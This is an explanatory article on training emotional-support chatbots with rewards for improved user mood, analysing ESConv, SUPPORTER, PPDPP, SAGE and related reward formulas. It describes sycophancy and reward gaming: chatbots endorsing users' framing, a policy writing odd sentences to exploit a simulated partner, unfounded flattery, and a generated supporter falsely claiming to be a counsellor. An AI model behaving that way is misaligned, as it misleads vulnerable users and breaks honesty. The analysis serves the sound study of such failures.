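# Rewarding improvement in the user's mood when training emotional-support chatbots

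## What is a mood reward in emotional-support training?

A mood reward is a training signal that rises with a user's positive emotion. Researchers use it to train chatbots for emotional support conversation, a dialogue of several turns in which a supporter tries to ease the distress of someone with a personal problem. The chatbot replies, an instrument estimates how the user now feels, and training makes the replies that led to better feelings more likely. The instrument may be an emotion classifier, a language model acting as a judge, or a simulated user, which is a second language model that plays the distressed person and keeps a score of that person's mood.

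Suppose a user writes that last night's quarrel was entirely a friend's fault. The friend turned up late to the user's birthday dinner, the user made a sharp remark, and the friend walked out. A chatbot could reply, "What a miserable end to your birthday. No wonder you're upset." It could say, "You did nothing wrong. Your friend was selfish and owes you an apology." Or it could say, "No wonder you're upset. It was your birthday. I do wonder how she took your remark, though. Did she say anything before she left?"

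"No wonder you're upset" is emotional validation, because it treats the feeling as understandable and leaves open whether the user's account is right. "You did nothing wrong" is agreement with the user's framing, because it endorses the user's version of what happened and who is to blame. Asking how the remark came across is honest challenge, which means questioning or correcting the account, however gently, when there is reason to. One reply can both validate the feeling and challenge the account.

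Sycophancy is agreement or flattery that a model offers because it pleases the user, not because it is warranted. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, base their definition on the same distinction between empathic support and endorsement. By that standard, "You did nothing wrong" is not automatically sycophantic, because the friend may really have behaved terribly. But the chatbot has heard only one side of the quarrel, so it has no grounds to judge who was at fault.

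People notice the difference to some extent. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people stories of conflicts at work or in private life, with AI replies at five levels from critical to highly flattering. Trust and perceived competence peaked at the neutral or mildly supportive levels and fell once the reply took the user's side outright. Warmth mostly followed the same pattern, but in personal relationship conflicts, such as a quarrel with a friend, it rose again at the most flattering level. The participants were rating replies to other people's stories, and Yu and Rau did not measure their mood. The levels also form a single scale from criticism to praise, so a reply that warmly validates the feeling and then questions the account has no obvious place on it.

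### Emotional support conversation and ESConv

The standard dataset for this task is ESConv. Liu, Zheng and colleagues built it for *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (2021) by pairing paid online workers, one seeking support and the other giving it. Before the chat, the seeker described a problem, picked an emotion and rated its intensity from 1 to 5. About three quarters of the conversations concerned a problem the seeker had at the time. After every two messages from the supporter, the platform asked the seeker whether those messages helped them feel better, and at the end the seeker rated the intensity again. Only 425 of the 5,449 people who applied to be supporters passed the required training tutorial.

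The original release holds 1,053 conversations, averaging about 30 messages and 23 minutes. Average intensity fell from 4.04 before the chat to 2.14 after it. Liu and colleagues take this as proof that the support worked, which is too generous because there was no comparison group and the conversations were chosen partly for having gone well. An improvement of at least one point was one of the criteria for including a conversation in the dataset. A conversation could miss that criterion and still qualify on the others, but the team then reviewed 130 such cases, concluded that most of the seekers had misread the scale, and revised 92% of the cases.

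ESConv has nonetheless been influential. The review *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026) counted 330 citations by June 2025 and describes the dataset as closely aligned with psychological counselling. However, *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) notes that the supporters were trained peers, not counsellors, and that they did things professional norms discourage, such as talking about themselves.

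Liu and colleagues started from the psychologist Clara Hill's model of helping, which has three stages: exploration, insight and action. Insight involves reinterpreting a person's behaviour and feelings, which they judged too difficult and risky for inexperienced supporters, so they replaced it with comforting. They also dropped "challenging", Hill's term for pointing out contradictions or irrational beliefs that the person does not see or does not want to change, because it usually takes professional experience. This was a sensible decision for crowdworkers with a short tutorial, but none of the eight strategies labelled in the data (questions, restatement, reflection of feelings, self-disclosure, affirmation and reassurance, suggestions, information, and "others") is specifically for challenging. A supporter who wanted to question the seeker's account had to do it under another heading.

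In one of the paper's examples, a person testing a model trained on ESConv said that a friend was drinking almost around the clock, and wondered about cutting off contact for a while. The model called it "a great idea" and added that it would do the same. The tester soon wrote that they felt better. Liu and colleagues present the chat as a success. A break from the friend may have been the right choice, but the model had asked only two questions before endorsing it, one of them about where the friend drank. The model had learned by imitating human supporters, without a mood reward, but a mood reward would have rewarded that reply because the tester reported feeling better.

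### Reinforcement learning on conversations

Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model to reproduce replies that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and each receives a numerical score called the reward. The model being trained is called the policy because it serves as a rule for choosing replies, assigning a probability to each possible next reply given the conversation so far. One full conversation is one trial, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total reward over a trial. For a conversation of T turns, the total reward is r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T.

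Designers have to choose when the reward arrives. *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems* (2018), an early study of a bus-information service, gave the user's sentiment as an immediate reward during the conversation. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, score a whole conversation by the simulated user's final emotion score, divided by 100. The choice can decide whether a challenge is worth making. Take two invented conversations in which the user starts at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100:

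| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Sum | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees throughout | 50 | 60 | 60 | 65 | 235 | 65 |
| Challenges at reply 2 | 50 | 35 | 55 | 75 | 215 | 75 |

If the reward at each turn is the current score, agreement wins by 20 points. If only the final score counts, the challenge wins by 10. Rewarding the change at each turn ranks the two conversations the same way as the final score, because the changes add up to the final score minus the starting score (10 − 15 + 20 + 20 = 35, which is 75 − 40). Rewarding the final score therefore favours a challenge that hurts first and helps later more than rewarding the current score does, but the help must still come before the conversation ends. If the user logs off angry after the second reply, the challenge loses under all three schemes, even if the user rings the friend the next morning to apologise.

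Most training in this area uses one of two algorithms. One is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. PPO runs the current policy through a batch of conversations and compares the rewards with predicted rewards, usually from a second network. It raises the probability of replies that did better than predicted and lowers the probability of those that did worse. It also clips each update, so that once a reply's probability has moved by more than a set margin, often 20%, moving it further in that direction brings no additional benefit under the training objective. This keeps a few lucky conversations from changing the model too much at once.

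Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced by Shao and colleagues in 2024, does not use PPO's forecasting network. It samples several attempts from the same starting point and scores each by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts with the same simulated user end at mood scores of 80, 70, 60 and 50, the average is 65, so training makes the replies that led to the 60 less likely, even if that user started at 40. PPO's forecast has a similar effect. Under either algorithm, an honest reply has to improve the user's mood about as much as the other replies the policy might have given, or training will make it less likely.

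### Where the mood is read

Nobody can measure a feeling directly from a chat, so every mood reward is based on an indirect estimate. Systems so far have drawn these estimates from four sources.

The cheapest is the supporter's own words. A classifier scores how positive the reply sounds, and no user is needed. Shin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *HappyBot*, trained a model this way as a comparison for their own method. When a speaker described freezing with fear at a Disney World roller coaster, it answered that this sounded like a lot of fun. The obvious weakness is that a cheerful reply scores well whatever it does to the person who receives it. (A reward for empathetic wording is a different thing. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation*, used PPO to bring the level of empathy in a model's replies close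 to that of reference replies, which says nothing about whether anyone's mood improved.)

The user's next message is a closer measure of the user's mood. Chat logs don't contain users' responses to replies the model has just generated, so Shin and colleagues trained a predictor to estimate the sentiment of the next message. Its predictions matched another classifier's labels about 71% of the time, and that classifier was itself about 91% accurate. *Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes SUPPORTER, a system that combines the reply's positivity with the user's next message. Even a perfect reading of the message would miss what people don't type. For example, someone can write "Thanks, you're right" because they feel relieved or because they have given up on the conversation.

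A third option is to ask a language model how the user is doing. In *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT read the conversation and choose one of four answers: the patient feels worse (−1), feels the same (−0.5), feels better (0.5), or has had the issue solved (1). They averaged ten sampled answers. Against labels from human annotators, this method scored 93.4 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs to 100, compared with 88.2 for a single sample. The model's judgments therefore largely match those of outside readers, who also have only the transcript to go on.

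That reward is highest for a solved problem, which is better than rewarding mood alone. But the threshold for ending a conversation as a success is 0.5, the value of "feels better", and each turn before the end subtracts 0.1. A conversation that reaches 0.7 on its third turn gets a total of about 0.5, and one that gets there on its seventh gets about 0.1. In the birthday quarrel, finding out what the friend said would take more turns, while saying "You did nothing wrong" might end the conversation at once.

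The most elaborate instrument is the simulated user's own score. In *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) give a language model a persona, a background story, a goal and a hidden intention, which is something the character wants from the conversation but doesn't say outright. After each reply, the model reasons about how such a person would react and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100. The score can pick up disappointment that the typed message politely hides, which a classifier or an outside judge may miss. But it may not match how real people would react, because it reflects one language model's idea of what comforts someone and the wishes the designers wrote into the character. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between the score and ratings on an established questionnaire about helping relationships, but a language model filled in the questionnaire,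 using the simulated user's inner thoughts.

None of the four includes information about whether the friend was really at fault, so a well-founded "You did nothing wrong" and a baseless one can earn the same reward. Anderson and colleagues argue that training comes to favour whatever signal is plentiful and immediate, while regret, repaired friendships and more accurate beliefs appear late or go unmeasured. Their argument is mainly about training on people's preferences between replies, but a mood reward is at least as immediate.

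Rewarding relief does not necessarily train a chatbot to favour agreement over honesty. Validation alone might raise the mood score as much as taking the user's side would, and a simulated user whose hidden intention is to understand what went wrong might give the question about the remark the highest score. The outcome depends on whether agreement is rewarded more than validation combined with a challenge, and on whether the policy discovers this during training.

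## How did the first systems reward positive emotion?

The first systems that learned from a user's mood aimed to complete tasks rather than to comfort the user. *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, a 2018 study of a bus-information system, estimated sentiment from the user's voice, wording and behaviour in the dialogue. Using that estimate in training made the dialogues shorter and more often successful. Annoyance was a useful sign that the system was doing badly, and the researchers could still check whether the user had got the bus information. Emotional support has no such check, so researchers who applied the idea there made improving the estimated mood the goal itself.

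### From user sentiment to PosEmoDial

In 2019, Shin and colleagues trained HappyBot, a chatbot whose reward was the predicted sentiment of the user's next message. They kept some imitation of human replies in the training objective because reinforcement learning can make a model's text hard to read. Crowdworkers rated replies to 50 dialogues on a scale from 1 to 5. HappyBot scored slightly higher on empathy than a version rewarded for the cheerfulness of its own replies (3.33 against 3.18), and the gap was larger on relevance (3.59 against 3.19). It told a speaker who had frozen at a roller coaster, "Oh wow! I bet you were scared."

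The same year, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, used the reactions of real people. Visitors to their website chatted with more than 40 different dialogue models over several months. The researchers computed rewards from the chat logs, based on signals including positive sentiment, shifts from negative to positive sentiment, and the length of the conversation. The advantage is that every reaction in the logs is a person's response to the reply just before it, but training on logs provides no way to test new replies, and the policy tends to overestimate the value of replies that the logs hardly cover. Jaques and colleagues therefore subtracted from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy's word choices move away from those of the original language model. Their visitors were having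 open-ended conversations, though, and a long chat is a less reliable sign of success when the user is in distress.

Su, Jhan and colleagues (2021), in *Put Chatbot into Its Interlocutor's Shoes*, replaced the human partner with a second chatbot that stayed fixed during training. The first chatbot writes a reply, the fixed one answers it, and a classifier rates the emotion of that answer for pleasantness and arousal. The closer the answer comes to a target emotion, the higher the reward. *CheerBots* (2021) also used a simulated human in training.

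Su and colleagues' method is the same whichever emotion the designer picks. Their paper opens with an example of making someone feel joyful, but its main results are for anxiety. Training cut the distance between the partner's answers and the anxiety target from about 1.8 to between 0.7 and 0.8.

Another of their experiments rewarded the chatbot for getting long answers. One partner's answers grew from under 4 words to about 10, but the chatbot did this by writing weird sentences that happened to trigger longer answers from that partner. This is an early example of a policy exploiting the quirks of a simulated user. Su and colleagues added a coherence reward to keep replies relevant, and found that training with several partners at once worked better in a trial with 19 people.

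Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogs with Positive Emotion Elicitation*, returned to conversations between people, starting with 1.2 billion two-person dialogues from Chinese social media. They kept a dialogue only if the person who opened it also wrote the last message, and if a classifier gave that message a probability above 90% of being positive. The resulting dataset, PosEmoDial, contains 819,391 dialogues, about 27% of which open with a negative message.

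Wang and colleagues also removed dialogues about renting, job hunting and blind dates, because these usually end with a word such as "thanks" or "good" without any change in mood. That was sensible, but people also write "thanks" at the end of conversations about heartbreak. Selecting dialogues by their endings also leaves out any conversation in which a friend said something true but unwelcome and the other person went quiet, even if the remark helped later.

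Wang and colleagues trained this system without reinforcement learning, by adding a term to the imitation objective. The term uses a lexicon that scores words for pleasantness, arousal and dominance. For a user who starts out unhappy, it multiplies the emotional distance between the reply and the user's first message by cos(πn/7), where n is the number of turns so far. The cosine is positive for the first three turns, so training draws the reply's wording towards the mood of that first message, and negative from the fourth turn, when training pushes the wording away from it.

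Human judges read 50 conversations in which another chatbot played the user. They judged that the system brought the user to a positive state, or kept them in one, in 70% of these conversations. The figure was 46% for the same base model trained on PosEmoDial without the extra terms, and 32% for the base model with neither PosEmoDial nor the extra terms.

### How SUPPORTER chooses a reply

SUPPORTER, which Zhou and colleagues built in 2023, also offers empathy first and encouragement later, but it uses reinforcement learning. They started with a small version of the chatbot BlenderBot and trained it on ESConv.

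The system can draw on eight small networks, called experts, after it reads the conversation and before it writes a reply. Four of them predict the positive and negative emotions in the user's latest message and in the user's next one. The other four predict the positive and negative keywords in the human supporter's reply and in the user's next message.

The policy picks an expert, and a decoder turns that expert's output into a short prompt, which is added to the conversation. The system does this twice before writing the reply. For someone who has just lost a job, it might first pick the expert on negative emotions in the latest message and then the one on positive emotions in the next message, which should produce sympathy followed by encouragement. Reinforcement learning therefore mainly teaches SUPPORTER which experts to pick. The decoder that writes the words continues to learn by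 imitating the replies in ESConv.

### What SUPPORTER's rewards measure

Both emotion rewards use a classifier, written here as f, that scores how positive a piece of text is. Zhou and colleagues give its accuracy at classifying emotions as 66%. The first reward, which they call conversation-level, is:

r_conv = Σ cos(π/2 · t/M) · [f(y) − f(c_t)], summed from t = 1 to T

Here y is the new reply, c_t is the user's message at turn t, T is the current turn, and M is the maximum number of turns, 10. The reward compares the reply's positivity with that of each message the user has sent so far, and gives the earliest messages the most weight.

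Suppose the reply is always 0.5 more positive than the user's messages. At turn 2, the two cosines are 0.988 and 0.951, so the reward is 0.5 × 1.939, or about 0.97. At turn 8, the eight cosines fall from 0.988 to 0.309 and add up to 5.70, so the reward is about 2.85. The reward keeps growing, but by a smaller amount each turn.

The user's earlier messages are fixed by the time SUPPORTER writes a reply, so the only part of this formula the reply can change is f(y), the positivity of the supporter's own words. This gives r_conv the same weakness as the reward that led Shin and colleagues' comparison model to call a frightening ride a lot of fun, except that the incentive to sound positive gets stronger as the conversation goes on. Making the reply 0.1 more positive adds 0.19 to r_conv at turn 2 and 0.57 at turn 8. A user who cheers up lowers r_conv, because the gap between the reply and the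 user's messages shrinks.

The second reward, called turn-level, brings in the user's next message, c_next:

r_turn = cos(π/2 · T/M) · cos(π/2 · |f(y) − f(c_next)|)

Zhou and colleagues describe no simulated user or live conversation in training, so c_next is apparently the next message in the ESConv recording. A seeker wrote it in response to a human supporter, who had said something else. It would be the same however tactless SUPPORTER's reply was, so it wouldn't show how a user responds to SUPPORTER.

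The r_turn reward is higher when the reply's tone matches that of the seeker's next recorded message. If the seeker is still miserable in that message, a gloomy reply scores higher than a hopeful one. Zhou and colleagues intended the match to become closer towards the end of the conversation, but the formula as printed weakens the incentive to match over time, because its first cosine falls to zero at turn 10. Closing a gap of 0.5 raises the reward by 0.28 at turn 2 but by only 0.09 at turn 8.

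Two coherence rewards are meant to keep the reply on topic. One classifier estimates whether the reply fits the conversation so far (85% accuracy), and another estimates whether it fits the recorded next message (77%). The system multiplies each estimate by exp(n/k − 1), where k is the number of keywords in the reply and n is how many of them are linked to keywords in the text the reply is compared with. The links come from a graph of words that tend to occur together in ESConv. The multiplier is 1 if every keyword has a link and about 0.37 if none does.

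The total reward is:

r = 0.1 · r_conv + 1.0 · r_turn + 0.1 · r_context + 1.0 · r_future

Zhou and colleagues chose the weights by trying 0.1 and 1.0 for each reward. The small weight on r_conv matters less than it might seem, because r_conv adds up over the turns while r_turn can never exceed 1. With a gap of 0.5 in both formulas, the two emotion rewards contribute the following amounts:

| Turn | r_conv | r_conv after weighting | r_turn |
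|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 2.17 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 2.85 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Together, r_conv and r_turn do roughly what Zhou and colleagues wanted. Suppose a reply is already 0.5 more positive than the recorded next message, and it becomes 0.1 more positive still. At turn 2, this change adds about 0.02 through the weighted r_conv and subtracts about 0.11 through r_turn, so the combined reward falls. At turn 8, it adds about 0.06 and subtracts about 0.04, so the combined reward rises. In the birthday quarrel, a neutral question about how the friend took the remark would then tend to get less reward for emotion than a cheerful sentence, whatever the user might have learned from answering it.

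### What SUPPORTER achieved

The main emotional measure in the evaluation was the same conversation-level reward that SUPPORTER was trained on. SUPPORTER scored 0.743, and the next best system, an older empathy model called MoEL that had no mood reward, scored 0.658. Zhou and colleagues found that MoEL often gave generic responses such as "I am glad I could help you", which the classifier scores as highly positive, so the measure is a poor guide to emotional support.

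Without the two emotion rewards, SUPPORTER's score dropped to 0.664, so the rewards did increase the score they were designed to raise. The differences on the turn-level measure were small. SUPPORTER scored 0.409, the best competing system scored 0.402, and SUPPORTER without the emotion rewards scored 0.391.

SUPPORTER's replies also fitted the conversation less well than those of the strongest competitors, scoring 0.681 on contextual coherence, against 0.723 for a system based on the language model BART and 0.710 for one based on BlenderBot. Zhou and colleagues consider this acceptable because eliciting positive emotion means moving away from negative topics. But users who come to talk about what went wrong may not want to change the subject.

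Before reinforcement learning, SUPPORTER has a warm start, in which it learns by imitating conversations from ESConv. Zhou and colleagues say that a version without the warm start greedily maximized its rewards at the expense of dialogue quality. Their figures support this only in part. Contextual coherence did fall, to 0.638, but this version didn't earn more of the conversation-level reward than the full system. Its emotion score was 0.673, higher than the 0.629 from the warm start alone but well below the full system's 0.743.

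Three crowdworkers acted out 100 negative situations from the test data, talking to pairs of systems as if seeking support. They judged SUPPORTER more supportive than the BlenderBot-based system in 59% of comparisons and less supportive in 34%. Against the BART-based system, the figures were 51% and 38%. This is better evidence than the automatic scores, since the workers could react to what each system wrote. But they were acting out other people's problems, and were asked which system seemed more likely to lift a user's mood. Zhou and colleagues also didn't ask them to compare SUPPORTER with the version that lacked the emotion rewards, so the preference may come from other parts of the design.

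In one published example, a user has lost a job after a dispute with management over a customer. Near the end, the user is confident of finding a better job within a few months. SUPPORTER calls the user "a very strong and intelligent person" and adds, "I am sure you will be successful in the new job market," though it has no basis for either statement. The human supporter in the original conversation had simply called the user's confidence a great outlook. Zhou and colleagues present SUPPORTER's reply as the kind of strong encouragement that helps people out of a negative situation. The reply may well have been pleasant to read, and it is also the kind that r_conv rewards most at that stage of a conversation.

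### PPDPP and the four-level reward

In 2023, Deng and colleagues used a language model to judge the state of a simulated patient who could react to each new reply, rather than to score the supporter's words.

PPDPP (short for plug-and-play dialogue policy planner) trains only a small model that chooses one of ESConv's eight support strategies at each turn. ChatGPT receives the chosen strategy as an instruction and writes the therapist's reply. ChatGPT also plays the patient and, in a third role, the judge, whose verdict on the four-step scale from "worse" to "solved" becomes the reward. Unlike later simulated users, the patient keeps no emotion score, so the judge has to infer the mood from the conversation.

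If three out of five sampled answers are "better" (0.5) and two are "solved" (1), the average is 0.7 and the conversation ends as a success. Deng and colleagues give inconsistent thresholds for success. Their main text requires an average of at least 0.5, so ten answers of "better" would be enough. Their appendix requires more than 0.5, which nine answers of "better" and one of "solved" would meet. Under either threshold, a conversation can count as a success even if most of the judge's answers say the problem isn't solved.

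Deng and colleagues tested the planner on 130 situations from ESConv, with a limit of eight turns per conversation:

| System | Success rate | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT without a planner | 76.9% | 5.10 |
| Planner trained by imitation only | 73.1% | 5.24 |
| Planner trained by reinforcement learning only | 83.8% | 4.68 |
| Planner trained by both | 84.6% | 4.56 |

Copying the human supporters' choice of strategies made ChatGPT slightly worse, and nearly all of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. With the full planner, ChatGPT succeeded in ten more of the 130 test conversations than it did without a planner. The same ChatGPT judge supplied the training reward and decided which test conversations counted as successes, so the result partly measures how well the planner learned to satisfy that judge.

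Deng and colleagues also had three people compare PPDPP's responses with those of other systems, including Ask-an-Expert, which gets advice from a second language model before each reply. The annotators preferred PPDPP's suggestions in 52% of comparisons and Ask-an-Expert's in 12%. They preferred Ask-an-Expert for comforting, by 27% to 14%, but PPDPP overall, by 34% to 24%. These results fit a reward that favours solving the problem quickly, though a system can give quick advice without questioning the user's account.

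Before relying on ChatGPT as the simulated patient, Deng and colleagues compared it with real conversations. Two annotators found ChatGPT's messages more natural than the human ones in 36% of multi-turn comparisons and less natural in 18%, with the rest tied. ChatGPT also did well at staying in role. Neither comparison measured whether the simulated patient's mood changed as a real person's would, which the reward depends on.

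### Predicting the seeker's final distress

*Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used a reward closer to ESConv's measure of success. A language model predicts how the seeker would rate their distress at the end of the conversation, from 1 to 5. The reward is the initial rating minus the predicted final one, so a fall from 4 to 2 gives a reward of 2.

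Hong and colleagues based their method on the fact that it is easier to see what someone should have said once the conversation is over. GPT-3.5 reads a finished ESConv dialogue, picks three places where the supporter could have done better, and suggests a replacement for each. The system chooses one of these at random, and a second model writes a new continuation from that point. GPT-3.5 then predicts the final distress rating, given ten real dialogues and their ratings as examples. Hong and colleagues used this method to expand the dataset to five times its original size, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the result.

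An example in the paper shows how this can affect honest challenge. A student complains that their parents are putting too much pressure on them about school. The human supporter replies that the parents probably just want what is best, and adds that they went through the same thing as a teenager. GPT-3.5's feedback is that this reply might invalidate the student's feelings, and it suggests telling the student that they sound overwhelmed and that their feelings deserve to be heard. The supporter's challenge was clumsy, since they knew nothing about the parents. But the suggested replacement drops the parents' point of view altogether. It could have validated the student's feelings and then asked what the parents might be worried about.

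The published continuation of this dialogue uses a different one of the three suggestions and also includes a false claim. When the student asks whether the supporter knows any counsellors who work for free, the supporter claims to be one. The reward model predicts that the student's distress falls from 4 to 2. The false claim may not have helped the score, but the reward model's instructions cover only how effective the dialogue was, not whether the supporter told the truth.

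Hong and colleagues also found that language models without further training gave "overly agreeable responses" as simulated seekers, which made the new conversations turn out too well. They therefore trained the model that writes the continuations on real ESConv dialogues, and sometimes used a version trained only on the quarter of dialogues with the lowest rewards. Deng and colleagues had only prompted ChatGPT to play the patient. Their therapist succeeded 77% of the time even without a planner, in at most eight turns of one short sentence each, perhaps partly because the patient was agreeable.

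In the final test, 15 people talked to each of five systems three times. Distress fell by an average of 1.7 points with Hong and colleagues' system, 1.4 with the runner-up, which had learned from the same rewritten dialogues by imitation alone, and 1.2 with GPT-3.5 given a simple prompt. Hong and colleagues' system had its clearest advantage in helpfulness, where it scored 4.2 out of 5 and the next best scored 3.4. On comforting, it tied with another system at 3.5. Unlike SUPPORTER's automatic scores and PPDPP's success rate, these ratings came from people who had taken part in the conversations. But the group was small, and the participants picked a problem from the ESConv dataset to discuss in every conversation, so it may not have been one they were facing themselves.

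## How does a simulated user produce an emotion score?

Ratings from people are slow and expensive to collect, and reinforcement learning may need scores for thousands of practice conversations. SAGE (Sentient Agent as a Judge) uses a simulated user's emotion score instead. Zhang and colleagues at Tencent released SAGE in May 2025 as a test for chatbots. Two months later, Wang and colleagues, also at Tencent, used its simulated users to train one.

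### How SAGE builds a character

A language model writes each simulated user's persona and background story from random inputs. For the persona, it receives an age, a few personality traits (such as anger, suspicion or anxiety) and three sentences the person might say to a friend. It uses these to make up a name, a job, habits, hobbies and a way of speaking.

To write the story, the model receives a topic, such as how to break up with a partner, and one of eight hidden intentions, such as wanting the other person to listen attentively. It writes what happened and when, what the character felt at each point, who is in conflict with whom, and which solutions the character has tried without success. Every character's goal is to have a heart-to-heart talk, and the instructions include the line "Your goal is to satisfy your emotional value through talking."

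Before the conversation starts, the model also writes rules for the character's reactions. These specify which kinds of reply fit the hidden intention and raise the emotion score, which kinds lower it, and how the character talks when the score is high, middling or low. The rules largely determine what counts as comforting, and Zhang and colleagues describe no step in which people with similar problems check them.

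### How a reply changes the score

After each reply, the model playing the user writes a five-part analysis. It works out what the chatbot was trying to say, judges whether the reply fits the character's purpose and hidden intention, describes the character's thoughts on reading it, and describes how the character feels about it. The fifth part is a number from −10 to +10, which SAGE adds to the previous score. The new total falls into one of five bands, and each band comes with an instruction for the character's next message:

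| Emotion score | Instruction for the next message |
|---|---|
| 100 | Thank the chatbot, say goodbye and end the conversation |
| 70 to 99 | Respond fairly positively |
| 40 to 69 | Have no positive or negative feelings |
| 10 to 39 | Respond fairly negatively |
| Below 10 | Say goodbye and end the conversation |

The model then writes the message in a separate step, using the band and the first four parts of the analysis. It sets the character's attitude, aim and tone before writing the words. The character may hint at what it needs but must not reveal the hidden intention. The chatbot sees only the message, not the score or the model's reasoning. The final score in the conversation is the chatbot's result.

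Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a character with a score of 40 says it has been going to a lot of events but something always feels missing. They show how replies from four chatbots each changed the score from 40. GPT-4o-Latest suggested that the person might be searching for a deeper connection, and the score rose to 50. OpenAI's o3 listed four possible "gaps" with exercises for closing them, and the score rose to 45. DeepSeek-R1 recommended paying attention to moments that make the person's eyes light up, and the score dropped to 35. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the feeling to a missing link in its own knowledge base, and the score dropped to 30.

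No reply can move the score by more than 10 points, so one very good or very bad reply can't decide a conversation. A character who starts at 40 needs at least six replies to reach 100 and at least four to fall below 10.

### The birthday quarrel in SAGE

Suppose the user from the birthday quarrel is a SAGE character called Mei, who starts at 40. Her hidden intention is to understand why her friend behaved as she did. According to her reaction rules, the score rises when a reply offers a plausible reason based on the details of the evening, and falls when a reply offers stock comfort. (Everything in this example is invented except the starting value and the procedure.)

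Mei writes that her friend ruined her birthday. The chatbot replies, "I'm so sorry. Your feelings are valid, and I'm here for you." According to the analysis, the reply is kind but doesn't mention the friend, so the score falls by 4 to 36. That score is in the negative band, and Mei's next message is curt.

The chatbot then asks whether anything had been going on with the friend that week. This fits the hidden intention, so the score rises by 7 to 43, which returns Mei to the neutral band. She becomes more forthcoming and mentions that her friend had come straight from a twelve-hour shift. The chatbot suggests that the friend may have arrived exhausted and already embarrassed about being late, so the sharp remark hurt more than Mei intended. This is an honest challenge to the idea that the friend simply ruined the evening. It is also the explanation Mei was hoping for, so the score rises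 by 9 to 52. If the conversation stopped there, Wang and colleagues' method would give the chatbot a reward of 0.52.

If Mei's hidden intention had instead been to have someone listen while she vented, the same three replies might change the score by +6, −2 and −8, leaving it at 36. The quarrel is the same in both versions, but the different intention makes the challenge the worst reply instead of the best.

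### What the score measures

Zhang and colleagues' prompt defines emotion as a combination of the character's feelings and "dialogue participation", and the total represents whether the character enjoys the current conversation and is engaged in it. This is closer to satisfaction with the chatbot than to emotional relief. The two usually go together, but someone whose mother has just died may find a conversation kind and absorbing and still feel dreadful, while someone else may feel much calmer after two messages and lose interest in chatting.

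The starting score of 40 makes more sense on this reading. It falls in the band where the character has no positive or negative feelings. That is a reasonable way to describe someone's opinion of a conversation that has barely begun, but an odd way to describe a person who has come to talk about loneliness. Similarly, a score of 100 means that the character is ready to say thank you and leave, although the problem in the background story has not changed.

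The hidden intention strongly influences the score because the model considers it in each of the first four parts of the analysis, either directly or through the reaction rules. The score therefore largely measures how well the chatbot has guessed an unstated request. This skill is useful, since people often complain about a problem without saying whether they want advice or sympathy. But people also change their minds. Mei might want to vent for ten minutes and only then wonder about her friend's side of things, whereas a SAGE character keeps one hidden intention throughout. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) similarly criticizes existing simulators for not explicitly modeling how several needs coexist and change over a conversation.

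A later simulator, *EmoHarbor* (2026), separately records how the user interprets the situation, what the user feels and what the user wants from the conversation. A researcher could use these records to spot a user who got what they asked for but felt no better, which SAGE's single number would not show.

### How well did the score hold up in tests?

Zhang and colleagues obtained their correlation of 0.82 using a 12-item version of the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire with statements such as "The other person is friendly towards me". DeepSeek-V3 filled it in after reading the simulated users' thoughts and feelings, which the same model had written while playing those users.

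Those thoughts and feelings are the third and fourth parts of the analysis, and the score change is the fifth. So the model might write that a character feels misunderstood, subtract six points, and later disagree with a statement about being understood. The correlation shows that the model's numbers match its own descriptions. A usable score needs that consistency, but the correlation could be just as high if a real person would have felt the opposite.

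The correlation of 0.79 with ratings of the dialogue is somewhat more independent evidence. DeepSeek-V3 produced these ratings from the transcript alone, judging how natural the conversation was, how attentive the chatbot was, and how much connection the user felt. But the transcript includes the user's messages, and the score had set their tone. If the user says goodbye angrily, a judge can tell that the conversation went badly without reading the chatbot's replies.

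Zhang and colleagues also tried different models as the user. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini 2.5 ranked ten chatbots in much the same order, with rank correlations from 0.84 to 0.94. But the scores depended heavily on the simulator, averaging 46.5 across all the chatbots with DeepSeek-V3 as the user and 64.8 with GPT-4o. In spot checks, GPT-4o rewarded superficial reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!", while DeepSeek-V3 was stricter about comfort that ignored the causes of the problem.

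The choice of simulator matters more for training than for a leaderboard, which depends on the order of the chatbots. In training, the policy learns from differences between conversations that may be quite similar. With DeepSeek-V3 as the user, the chatbots' averages ran from about 19 to 66. Simulators can rank chatbots that far apart in the same order and still differ on whether to score "Everything will be fine!" as +5 or −5. The four simulators may also share the same errors about what comforts people, since all are large language models.

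In the only check that involved people, four annotators looked at 100 points in the conversations and said whether the user's score should go up or down. On average, the simulator agreed with an annotator 85.3% of the time, more often than the annotators agreed with each other (78.5%). The annotators also found its reasoning plausible in 89.5% of cases.

This is good evidence that SAGE plays its characters as written. But the annotators had the same information as the simulator, including the hidden intention and the reaction rules. Anyone who has read that Mei dislikes stock comfort will predict that it lowers her score. The annotators also judged only the direction of the change, so +1 and +10 counted as the same answer, although the difference would matter a lot in training.

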